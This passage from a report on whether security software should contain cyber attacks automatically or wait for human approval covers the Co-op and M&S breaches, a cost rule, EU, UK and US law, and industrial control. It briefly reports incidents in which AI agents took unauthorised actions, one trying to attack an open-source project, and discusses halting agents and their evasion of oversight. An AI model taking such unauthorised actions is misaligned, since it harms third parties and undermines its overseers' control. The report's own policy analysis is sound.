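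Co-op thus let software take the narrow actions, against one account and a list of addresses, while people decided on the broad ones. The broad actions forced its depots back to manual ordering. Its legal services business also stopped taking new clients, because staff there logged in by the route that Elsey's team had closed. Co-op (2026) later attributed an estimated £285 million of lost revenue to its own "protective action", along with £107 million of lost profit. Retail Times breaks the lost profit down into £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs.

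There is fairly good evidence that disconnection kept ransomware from running at Co-op. Elsey says so, and so do the hackers, who complained in the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* that Co-op had taken its own services offline before their ransomware could run. They had no obvious reason to invent a failure, although they may have wanted to make Co-op's managers look reckless. The added benefit of the pause on 2 May is harder to judge, because the automatic block had already stopped the contacts that Co-op knew about.

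Only part of Co-op's response was early. It restricted the first account within minutes but paused the affected part of its network seven days after the first alert. By then the attackers had copied members' data. City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* reports that 6.5 million members were affected. The hackers claimed to have been inside Co-op's network for some time before anyone noticed, which contradicts Elsey's account of detection within the hour.

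The comparison with M&S is weaker still, because the companies differed in much more than when they disconnected.

| | M&S | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| From entry to detection | Two days | About an hour, by the company's account |
| Layout of the network | Old and new systems, closely connected | Separate segments, with payments cut off from the rest |
| Who shut systems down | The company | The company |
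| Online shopping | Suspended for nearly seven weeks | Continued throughout |
| Estimated loss of profit | £300 million before insurance | £107 million |
| That loss as a share of the previous year's profit | About a third | About four-fifths |

Both companies disconnected systems, so that decision alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Co-op's segmented network would have slowed the attackers whatever its staff decided, and it also let staff disconnect one part while keeping the shops and website running. M&S could not separate its systems as cleanly, and it had more to lose online, where it makes about a third of its clothing and home sales.

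The last row of the table is only a rough guide because it uses a different measure of profit for each company. For M&S, it compares the £300 million estimate with the £881.1 million of adjusted profit that M&S (2026) reports for the year before the attack. The row still shows that Co-op suffered serious financial harm. Early disconnection probably spared Co-op a longer rebuild, but these two cases can't show how much money it saved.

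### A rule for when to ask a person

One way to choose between acting at once and asking a person is to compare expected costs, meaning each possible cost multiplied by its probability. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- q, the chance that the alert is true
- H(m), the harm from a true attack if the machine acts at once
- H(h), the harm if a person approves the action later
- H(n), the harm if the person wrongly rejects it
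- r, the chance of that wrong rejection
- s, the share of false alarms that the person catches
- F, the cost of a false isolation

If the machine acts at once, it limits the harm when the alert is true and causes a false isolation when it is not. The expected cost is

qH(m) + (1−q)F

If a person decides, a true alert ends in late approval or wrongful rejection. A false alarm costs F only when the person fails to catch it. The expected cost is

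q[(1−r)H(h) + rH(n)] + (1−q)(1−s)F

Acting at once is better when the first cost is lower than the second. Moving the terms with F to one side gives

q[(1−r)H(h) + rH(n) − H(m)] > (1−q)sF

The left side is the extra harm from asking about a true alert, and the right side is the saving from asking about a false one.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that ransomware reaches 40 more computers during the approval delay and each costs £10,000 to rebuild, so H(h) − H(m) is £400,000. Suppose also that nine alerts in ten are true (q = 0.9), and that the person never rejects a true alert (r = 0) and catches four false alarms in five (s = 0.8). The left side is then 0.9 × £400,000, or £360,000, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.8 × F, or 0.08F. The two sides are equal when F is £4.5 million. The machine should act at once if F is lower than that and ask for approval if F is higher.

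Wrongly isolating an office worker's laptop costs perhaps a few hundred pounds of lost work, far below the break-even. A refinery that loses £1 million a day and needs a week to restart would exceed it, at £7 million. For some systems, the result depends on how quickly staff notice the mistake. Norman told MPs that M&S lost about £10 million of profit for each week without online sales. At that rate, a false isolation of the web shop would reach the £4.5 million break-even in just over three days.

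The break-even depends heavily on q. The next table shows it for four values of q, with and without wrongful rejections. The right-hand column uses an assumed £5 million for H(n) − H(m), the extra harm from rejecting a true alert instead of containing it immediately.

| Chance that the alert is true (q) | Break-even F if the person rejects no true alerts (r = 0) | Break-even F if the person rejects one true alert in ten (r = 0.1) |
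|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £56,000 | £119,000 |
| 0.5 | £500,000 | £1.1 million |
| 0.9 | £4.5 million | £9.7 million |
| 0.99 | £49.5 million | £106 million |

The rule lets a machine isolate a laptop without human approval even when nine alerts in ten are false, because wrongly isolating a laptop does so little harm. For a system whose isolation would do much more harm, the decision depends heavily on how accurate the detection is. Wrongful rejections also strengthen the case for automatic containment. If a person dismisses one true alert in ten, the break-even roughly doubles, because even rare rejections of real attacks do so much damage.

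The other two influences are the person's skill and speed. If the person approves everything (s = 0), the right side of the rule is zero, and asking them only adds delay. If they answer quickly, asking becomes worthwhile for more systems. For example, if an analyst on duty can decide alone and the harm from delay falls from £400,000 to £50,000, the break-even drops from £4.5 million to about £560,000, with the other numbers as in the first example.

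### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alert separately, but mistakes often come in groups. Isolating one of a company's two login servers may cause almost no disruption, while isolating both stops everyone from working. McAfee's software would have passed the test for each computer separately, since losing one office computer does little harm. An organisation therefore has to apply F to everything the software might isolate for the same reason, and it may want to cap how many machines the software can isolate without human approval.

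The rule also measures all harm in money. If isolating a system could injure or kill someone, an organisation may decide that no saving elsewhere justifies letting software isolate it without human approval.

Its inputs are uncertain, and q is easy to overestimate. Stefan Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that real attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that software examines 100,000 events a day, one of which is an attack, and that it catches 90% of attacks but also flags one harmless event in 10,000. It will average about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day, so q is about 0.08. A manager who heard that the software was wrong about only one harmless event in 10,000 might have guessed 0.99. With the first example's other numbers, the break-even is £45,000 at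 the actual q and £49.5 million at the manager's guess.

Estimating F requires knowing what depends on each system, and many companies don't know this. In the UK Parliament transcript, Norman advised other boards to keep a rigorous map of how systems connect, what each server hosts and who has access to it. He called this elementary, but M&S had old systems in many places, some installed by contractors it probably no longer used.

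An attacker can also exploit the rule. Someone who knows which signs trigger isolation can fake them on the server a company most needs, and the software will then cause the damage by isolating it. Even if the alert correctly indicates that an attacker is present, isolating the server still harms the company. Because the attacker has picked the system with the highest F, an average from past alerts is no guide. This is one reason to exempt critical systems from automatic isolation.

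Finally, the rule allows only two options. Co-op used a third, in which its software immediately blocked known addresses and its staff then decided whether to pause the rest. Taking a mild action immediately can reduce the harm from delay while a person considers a severe one.

### Published models of intrusion response

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), by Wenke Lee and colleagues, describes a system that responds to an attack only if the damage is at least as large as the cost of responding. The cost of a false alarm, which corresponds to F, is the cost of the response plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate users. The model can represent delay, because it allows for an attack having done part of its damage before the response begins, but it has no separate term for a person's mistakes. Lee and colleagues warned that such costs differ from site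 to site and are hard to state in money, and they used relative scales instead.

Other researchers refined both sides of the comparison. *A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (2007), by Natalia Stakhanova and colleagues, describes a system that can respond before an attack is certain. It weights the expected damage by the system's confidence, which plays much the same role as q. *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2002), by Thomas Toth and Christopher Kruegel, models the harm done by the response. The model records which users and services depend on which others, then calculates how much each would lose from a proposed action, such as a new firewall rule or a disabled account. It picks the action that does the least damage. The model resembles the map Norman recommended and could help an organisation estimate F when several systems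 go down together.

These models mainly compare responding with not responding, or one response with another. The rule above includes the choice between responding and not responding as a special case. A person who rejects every alert, true or false (r = 1 and s = 1), has the same effect as no response at all, and the rule becomes

q[H(n) − H(m)] > (1−q)F

If q is 0.9 and an attack that nobody contains causes £5 million of extra harm, the break-even is £45 million, ten times the figure when a competent person answers late. A vendor will therefore make a much stronger case for automatic isolation by comparing it with doing nothing than by comparing it with a telephone call to someone able to decide.

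## What cross-sector law and official guidance require

An organisation can weigh delay against false isolation only where the law leaves it the choice. Several laws and official guides apply across sectors, to hospitals, water companies and cloud providers alike. Each treats containment in one of four ways:

- It requires a human decision, so the machine may not act until a person agrees.
- It requires an accountable human, who must answer for the system, watch it or be able to stop it, but need not approve each action.
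- It permits automatic containment, often only because nothing in it forbids a machine to act.
- It requires automatic containment, so the machine must respond by itself.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and most security tools are not in that category. Oversight is broader than approval, so even for high-risk systems, contrary to a common claim, the article does not forbid AI to contain an attack until a person has approved.

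Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
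- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list does not include prior approval. A person can reverse an isolation only after the system has carried it out, and can use a stop button only while the system is running. A human on the loop can do everything listed. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

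Article 14(5) requires prior human confirmation for only one type of system, AI that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Since the legislators wrote an approval step into that paragraph and left it out of the others, it is hard to read one into the rest of the article.

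Whether irreversible actions need prior approval is still arguable. Oversight has to be effective, and the power to reverse an action is no use once the action has ruined a production process. A regulator could reasonably argue that only prior approval gives effective oversight of such actions. That argument depends on how severe the action is, so it would not apply to isolating a receptionist's laptop.

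### Why most security tools are not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or the product itself, if the product needs an independent assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospitals and banks are not listed under that heading, so software that isolates a hospital's file server would have to qualify as high-risk in some other way.

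For the sectors that do appear, how the Act applies depends almost entirely on the term "safety component". Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and its consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft classes a system as high-risk under the infrastructure heading only if it meets three conditions. The system must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed sectors, and the organisation using it must be one that a government has designated a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. The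 same tool can therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a smaller one. The vendor may not know whether its tool is high-risk, because operators don't have to disclose their designation and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples drawn from the draft, includes one very close to containment. An AI system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic for cyber threats and alerts security staff to suspicious activity is out of scope. The Commission notes that the system serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the OT that controls the grid.

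This example supports the view that security tools fall outside Article 14, but only for tools that raise alerts, because the system it describes does not isolate anything. Another of the Commission's out-of-scope examples is a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages. It is out of scope partly because it does not act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. A tool that isolates equipment without human approval does act by itself, and a false alarm could lead it to cause an outage.

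The examples are also hard to reconcile. The Commission treats a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. The system is not high-risk if it flags anomalies for an operator to check, because it then merely enriches the operator's decision. In both cases a person reads a report of an anomaly and decides what to do. The difference seems to be how directly the report bears on a critical function, and an operator could easily misjudge that.

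Two weeks after the consultation closed, the EU changed the definition of a safety component in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger the health and safety of people or property. But it now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant only for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. It does not name cybersecurity among these exclusions, so the exemption for security tools still rests on Recital 55.

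### A security tool that can also stop a pump

A tool sold for cybersecurity is hard to classify when it can affect a physical process. For example, if a water company that is a critical entity installs an AI security tool at a pumping station, whether the tool is high-risk depends on what the company lets it do.

If the tool only watches the station's network and alerts the SOC, it matches the Commission's energy-grid example and is not high-risk.

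The company might also let the tool cut the link between the office network and the station while the pumps keep running under local control. The purpose is still cybersecurity, so the Recital 55 exemption probably still applies. But the tool no longer works independently of the OT, so the Commission's example gives less support for the exemption.

Now suppose that the tool can stop a pump when it detects signs that an intruder has taken control and is about to burst a water main. Preventing the burst is a physical safety purpose, and it fits one of the six safety functions listed in McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, controlling or limiting possible harm. The tool no longer serves cybersecurity alone, so the exemption should not apply and the company should treat the tool as high-risk.

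The most uncertain case is a tool that its vendor intends purely for cybersecurity but that can accidentally stop a pump by isolating a controller the pump needs to run. The tool has no safety function under the amended definition, because its intended purpose is not physical safety. But a component also qualifies if its malfunction could endanger people, as this tool's could if the pump supplies fire hydrants. A literal reading of the article makes the tool high-risk, while Recital 55 suggests that it is not. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, but they could well use this one to interpret it. Until a court or the final guidelines settle the point, a cautious company would assume that the tool is high-risk or remove its ability to isolate the controller.

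The Commission's other examples give some support for removing the AI tool's power to stop pumps. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is outside the high-risk category because the existing safety systems keep working independently, and so is a tool for forecasting electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A water company has a stronger case that its AI tool is also outside the category if it confines the tool to network traffic and leaves the decision to stop pumps to a separate safety system.

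Even if the tool were classified as high-risk, a person would not have to approve each shutdown. The company would need people who can monitor the tool, reverse its actions and halt it in a safe state. The stop button halts the tool, not the pump, so pressing it just after the tool has shut the pump down may leave the pump off. Someone therefore has to work out in advance which condition is safe.

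### When these duties begin

The AI Act originally applied the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, Article 14 imposes no duties concerning containment.

A vendor that has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Security products seldom stay the same for long, since vendors retrain their detection models and add new responses. Giving a tool that used to raise alerts the power to isolate machines looks like a significant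 change. A routine update to its detection model probably is not, but vendors and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant.

### Locked accounts and data protection law

Locking a person's account can raise questions about that person's rights, which isolating a server seldom does, so European law comes closer to requiring a human decision for account lockouts.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are both based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

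Most security locks are too brief to have the legal or similarly significant effect needed for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A nurse locked out of email for twenty minutes is inconvenienced, but a delivery driver locked out of the app that assigns work loses income, and a patient locked out of an online pharmacy may miss medication. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Blocking an anonymous visitor's IP address will rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect unless it shuts someone out of a service they depend on.

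A decision can still meet Article 22's first condition when a person approves everything the software proposes. In the Uber case, the judges were not satisfied that staff had played more than a token part. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automatically calculated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, if a SOC analyst locks every account that the software scores above 90, a court might treat the score as the decision.

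Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions on three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but all of this can happen after the software has locked them out. Recital 71 lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A general duty to handle cyber incidents probably doesn't provide that authorisation by itself, because it contains no safeguards for the person locked out.

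Article 22 therefore requires a human decision only when a lock seriously affects someone and none of the three grounds applies. An organisation can usually avoid such cases by letting software impose a short lock, which cuts off the attacker at once, and having an analyst decide whether to extend it.

The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way if they tell the person affected, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records or biometric identification. UK law therefore allows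 software to lock an ordinary account without prior human approval, provided these safeguards are in place, including a person available to intervene afterwards.

### What NIS2 asks of management

NIS2 is the EU directive on cyber security in important sectors, including energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. It takes effect through national laws, which differ in detail. Banks and other financial firms follow a separate EU regulation, DORA, on many of the same points.

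Article 20 of NIS2 requires management bodies, such as boards of directors, to approve the organisation's measures for managing cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training so that they can judge the risks. National law must also make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the organisation breaks its duties. In serious cases involving the most important organisations, authorities can seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from exercising managerial functions.

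The board therefore approves the measures, not each containment action. Those measures must include incident handling, which the directive defines to include containment. A board could approve a policy that lets software isolate any office computer automatically, or one that requires a telephone call first. The directive allows either if the measures are appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

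Under that standard, a regulator could fault a slow approval process as well as reckless automation. If a hospital's on-call manager regularly takes an hour to answer while ransomware spreads, a regulator could ask why the board approved this arrangement. The directive also requires business continuity, so a board that let software cut off the intensive care network on a weak alert would face the same question.

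The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules for cloud companies, data centres, managed security providers and some other digital businesses. These companies must automate their monitoring as far as is feasible. They must also have containment procedures, but the rules do not require them to automate containment or to obtain approval for it. MDR providers often fall into the managed security category, so these rules often apply to them.

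### United States federal standards

US federal agencies must let machines act without human approval in some cases under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A federal standard requires agencies to apply controls from the catalogue to their information systems, except for national security systems. Each agency starts from a baseline for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems and then adapts it. Contractors that run systems for the government usually take on the same duties by contract. A private hospital or power company may use the catalogue voluntarily.

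The incident-handling control, IR-4, requires agencies to have an incident-handling capability that includes containment, but leaves much of the choice about containment to them. For moderate- and high-impact systems, enhancement IR-4(1) also requires automated mechanisms to support the process, but tools that gather and analyse evidence are enough to satisfy it.

Enhancement IR-4(5) goes further, requiring an agency that adopts it to have a configurable capability to disable a system automatically when security violations specified by the agency occur. NIST left IR-4(5) out of all three baselines, so an agency must adopt it only if the agency or a higher authority decides so. NIST's warning about conflicts with continuity of operations, noted earlier, may explain the omission.

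The catalogue's strict requirements are in its less conspicuous parts. Under control AC-7, which is in all three baselines, the system must respond automatically when a user exceeds the limit on failed logins, for example by locking the account, delaying the next attempt or notifying an administrator. Under enhancement SI-7(5), which is for high-impact systems, the system must automatically shut down, restart or apply other safeguards the agency has chosen when a check finds that someone has altered software or data without permission. Neither control requires anyone to approve the response at the time, and adding an approval step would defeat the purpose of both.

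These are old, simple responses to clearly defined events. A password check has a definite result, whereas unusual file activity might be ransomware or a backup. AC-7 is therefore weak evidence that federal policy favours letting AI isolate servers.

NIST's current incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, allows security technology to contain an incident automatically or responders to choose and carry out the action by hand. The Cybersecurity Framework, on which the guide is built, also gives the example of an outside company that contains incidents on an organisation's behalf. Unlike the control catalogue, the guide is voluntary.

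The US government can also order containment directly. In December 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down SolarWinds Orion, a network management product into which attackers had inserted a back door. Officials made this decision after judging the evidence, and the agencies had to comply, though they could have used automated tools to carry out the order.

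### Official guidance on AI agents

The strongest official language favouring prior approval is in non-binding guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in spring 2026 by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advises organisations to prevent AI agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. It suggests checkpoints for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. It also advises that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

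The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models. Its main scope includes an AI agent that investigates an alert about one program rewriting several hundred files in a minute and then chooses to isolate the hospital's file server, which would surely count as high-impact. A fixed rule that isolates any machine with that activity is outside the main scope.

The agencies recommend agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, might rule out using such an agent in the hospital's defences. The hospital could still use an agent to gather evidence and propose an isolation. It could also let the agent isolate a spare laptop if the hospital's risk assessment showed that the action was minor and easy to undo. The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so isolating the laptop would be classified differently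 from isolating the server.

In the same document, the agencies also recommend automatic containment of the agents themselves. When an agent behaves unexpectedly, controls should restrict its permissions without waiting for a person, and monitoring may trigger a pause. The agencies' reason is that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is equally true of attackers. The two recommendations are consistent if the main concern is the consequences of an error. Restricting an agent's permissions after a false alarm usually does little harm, while an agent that wrongly resets a system may do lasting damage.

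In May 2026, the NCSC issued the UK's own summary of the guidance, which emphasises accountability. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC says an organisation should decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy the agent, its safeguards and the consequences. A hospital can meet all of these expectations and still let the agent contain low-risk machines without human approval.

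The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 puts more weight on stopping agents. It followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried unsuccessfully to attack an open-source software project.

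The NCSC advises organisations to keep human oversight of higher-risk activity, with a named person responsible, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Organisations should also be able to halt their own agents immediately, if necessary by cutting the agents' access to the network and to the AI model that runs them. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the agency as saying that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell which organisation an agent belongs to, so that a victim knows whom to contact.

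Halting a containment agent during an attack also halts the defence. It does not reconnect machines the agent has already isolated, and if nothing else is scheduled to release them, they stay isolated until someone reconnects them by hand. A hospital that follows the advice therefore needs a second way to contain attacks and a list of what the agent has changed.

Some of this advice may become law in the UK. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against risks that include AI systems evading human oversight. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has indicated that the focus would be on reporting and disclosing incidents. A reporting duty would not require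 human approval of containment.

### Acting on systems that belong to others

The freedom described so far applies only within the organisation's own systems. A hospital may block an attacker's address at its own firewall, but neither its staff nor its automated tools may log in to the attacker's server and delete the stolen files.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one intentionally by sending it code or commands without authorisation. It contains no exception for self-defence. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the national laws that implement the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems impose similar limits. The preamble to NIS2 encourages active cyber protection but excludes offensive measures from it.

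Whether a containment action is legal depends more on permission than on ownership. A hospital can isolate a virtual server it rents from a cloud company because the contract gives it control of the server. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a tool that attacks the source of an intrusion may disable another victim's system, perhaps another hospital's. Human approval does not make such a counterattack legal, because a manager cannot give permission for action against somebody else's system.

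The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2017 and again in 2019, would have created an exception allowing victims to enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes. Congress did not pass it.

President Trump's memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), creates a programme that allows vetted American companies to spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. *White House Establishes Program*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, traces the idea to the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy, which promised to "unleash the private sector".

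Two executive directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop at once and report what happened. The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

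This arrangement fits within existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies, and the memorandum places the companies' work under that kind of federal authority. A company acting outside the programme gains no new protection. Companies may still carry out defensive operations that were already lawful, so the memorandum does not change how a hospital or its MDR provider may isolate the hospital's own machines.

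The programme is also too slow for containment. A company that sees ransomware spreading at 2:00 a.m. cannot draw up an operation, submit it and wait for two departments to coordinate. The memorandum allows officials to automate parts of the process, but not to skip the written approval. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether it works. The memorandum gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish operating procedures.

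Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, generalises from the memorandum and proposes that governments set in advance the thresholds at which technology providers may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an AI agent. Public authorities would take over when containment required more, and entering a foreign network would always need government authorisation. Companies can usually take these measures on their own systems already, so the proposal would mainly help a cloud provider that hosts a customer's agent and is unsure whether the contract allows it to stop that agent.

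### The texts by group

Some texts could go in more than one group. The table places each according to its main effect on containment.

| Group | Text | Who has to follow it | What it means for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a human decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations under EU data protection law | A person must decide if a lock or block seriously affects someone and no exception applies |
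| Requires a human decision | White House memorandum, August 2026 | Companies in the US programme | Officials approve each operation against foreign criminal groups in writing |
| Requires a human decision | Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, 2026 | Nobody; it is advice | A person approves an agent's high-impact actions beforehand |
| Requires an accountable human | AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | People can monitor, override and stop the system |
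| Requires an accountable human | NIS2, Article 20 | Management bodies in the sectors covered, through national law | The board approves and oversees the measures, not each action |
| Requires an accountable human | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Nobody; it is advice | A named person is responsible, and the organisation can halt its agents at once |
| Permits automatic containment | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Organisations under UK data protection law | Software may lock an account; for significant decisions, a person must review on request |
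| Permits automatic containment | NIST SP 800-61r3 | Nobody; it is advice | Technology or responders may contain the incident |
| Permits automatic containment | NIST SP 800-53, IR-4(5) | US federal agencies that adopt it | Software disables a system after violations that the agency has specified |
| Requires an automatic response | NIST SP 800-53, AC-7 | US federal agencies | The system reacts by itself to repeated failed logins, for example with a lock |
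| Requires an automatic response | NIST SP 800-53, SI-7(5) | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems | The system shuts down, restarts or applies other safeguards after unauthorised changes |

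## Electricity, pipelines, nuclear plants and other industrial control

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors in response. An infected PLC may keep running its process correctly for months, while isolating it can immediately leave operators unable to see or change the process. The rules for industrial plants therefore protect operators' control more firmly than the cross-sector laws do. But these plants also rely on other machines that must disconnect a power line or shut down a reactor before anyone could approve it.

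### How isolating a controller can cause a spill

Suppose a chemical works keeps caustic soda in a 10-cubic-metre tank that feeds a production line. The tank currently contains 7 cubic metres. A pump adds 12 cubic metres an hour, and the line normally draws the same amount. Engineers have programmed the PLC beside the pump to stop it when the tank reaches 9 cubic metres. The PLC receives the level over the plant network from an instrument on the tank and passes it to a screen in the control room.

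At 2:00 a.m., security software finds an unfamiliar program exchanging data with the PLC and isolates the PLC. The alert is correct. An intruder has got in but has only read data so far.

The operators first lose their view of the current level. The screen either marks the last reading as out of date or keeps showing 7 cubic metres, depending on how engineers set it up.

The PLC keeps working from the last reading it received, which is below 9, so the pump stays on. At first this does no harm, because the line draws off as much as the pump adds. At 2:05 the line stops for a product change, and the level starts to rise by 0.2 cubic metres a minute.

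The operator has also lost control, because a stop command from her screen cannot reach the PLC. Someone has to go to the pump and switch it off by hand. If nobody gets there in time, the tank overflows at 2:20. If the software had left the PLC connected, the PLC would have stopped the pump at 2:15, despite the infection.

Engineers can design a plant to avoid this. They might program the PLC to stop the pump when it loses the level reading, although the line could then run dry. Or they might wire a float switch directly to the pump, so that the switch works without a network. The security software usually has no information about either precaution.

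Leaving the PLC connected is also risky because the intruder could raise the 9-cubic-metre limit and cause the same spill deliberately. A third option is to cut the link between the office network and the control network while leaving the PLC, the tank and the screen able to communicate. This shuts out an intruder who came in through the office network, but not one who uses a supplier's separate connection or has already left a program inside to do the damage.

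Ending containment also takes care. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a software replica of a small plant in which resetting a PLC changes its network address and passwords. The operators' screens and the engineering workstation must receive the new address before anyone can supervise the PLC again.

Plants have had accidents of this kind without any attacker. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated the software on a business computer and restarted it. The restart reset data on the control network. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours.

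Losing the view of a system can be far more serious. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy failed soon after 2:14 p.m. without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Without alarms, the operators did not understand how weak their network had become. By 4:13 p.m., about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The US–Canadian task force on the blackout concluded that operators might have prevented it by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time.

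### The rule on essential functions

The main security standards for industrial control are the IEC 62443 series from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the introduction to part 3-3, which covers whole control systems, IEC (2013) writes that security measures "should not have the potential to cause loss of essential services and functions", and that office security measures, as organisations often deploy them, do have this potential. IEC also says that a temporary loss of a non-essential function, such as engineering support in some plants, may be acceptable.

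Clause 4.2 of the standard makes this a requirement. Security measures "shall not adversely affect essential functions" of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions include automatic safety functions, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. Isolating the PLC at the chemical works removed that ability and damaged control of the process.

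The clause also forbids locking accounts that essential functions depend on, even temporarily. An automatic lock of the kind AC-7 allows could shut a control-room operator out during an emergency, perhaps because an attacker had deliberately typed the wrong password.

IEC 62443 allows isolation at the edge of the control system. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the standard divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted connections between them. An intruder in the office zone cannot easily move into a substation's control room. For the higher security levels, the control system must be able to block all traffic across its boundary, which the standard calls island mode, while keeping essential functions running. Designers therefore have to make sure in advance that the plant can run without outside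 connections.

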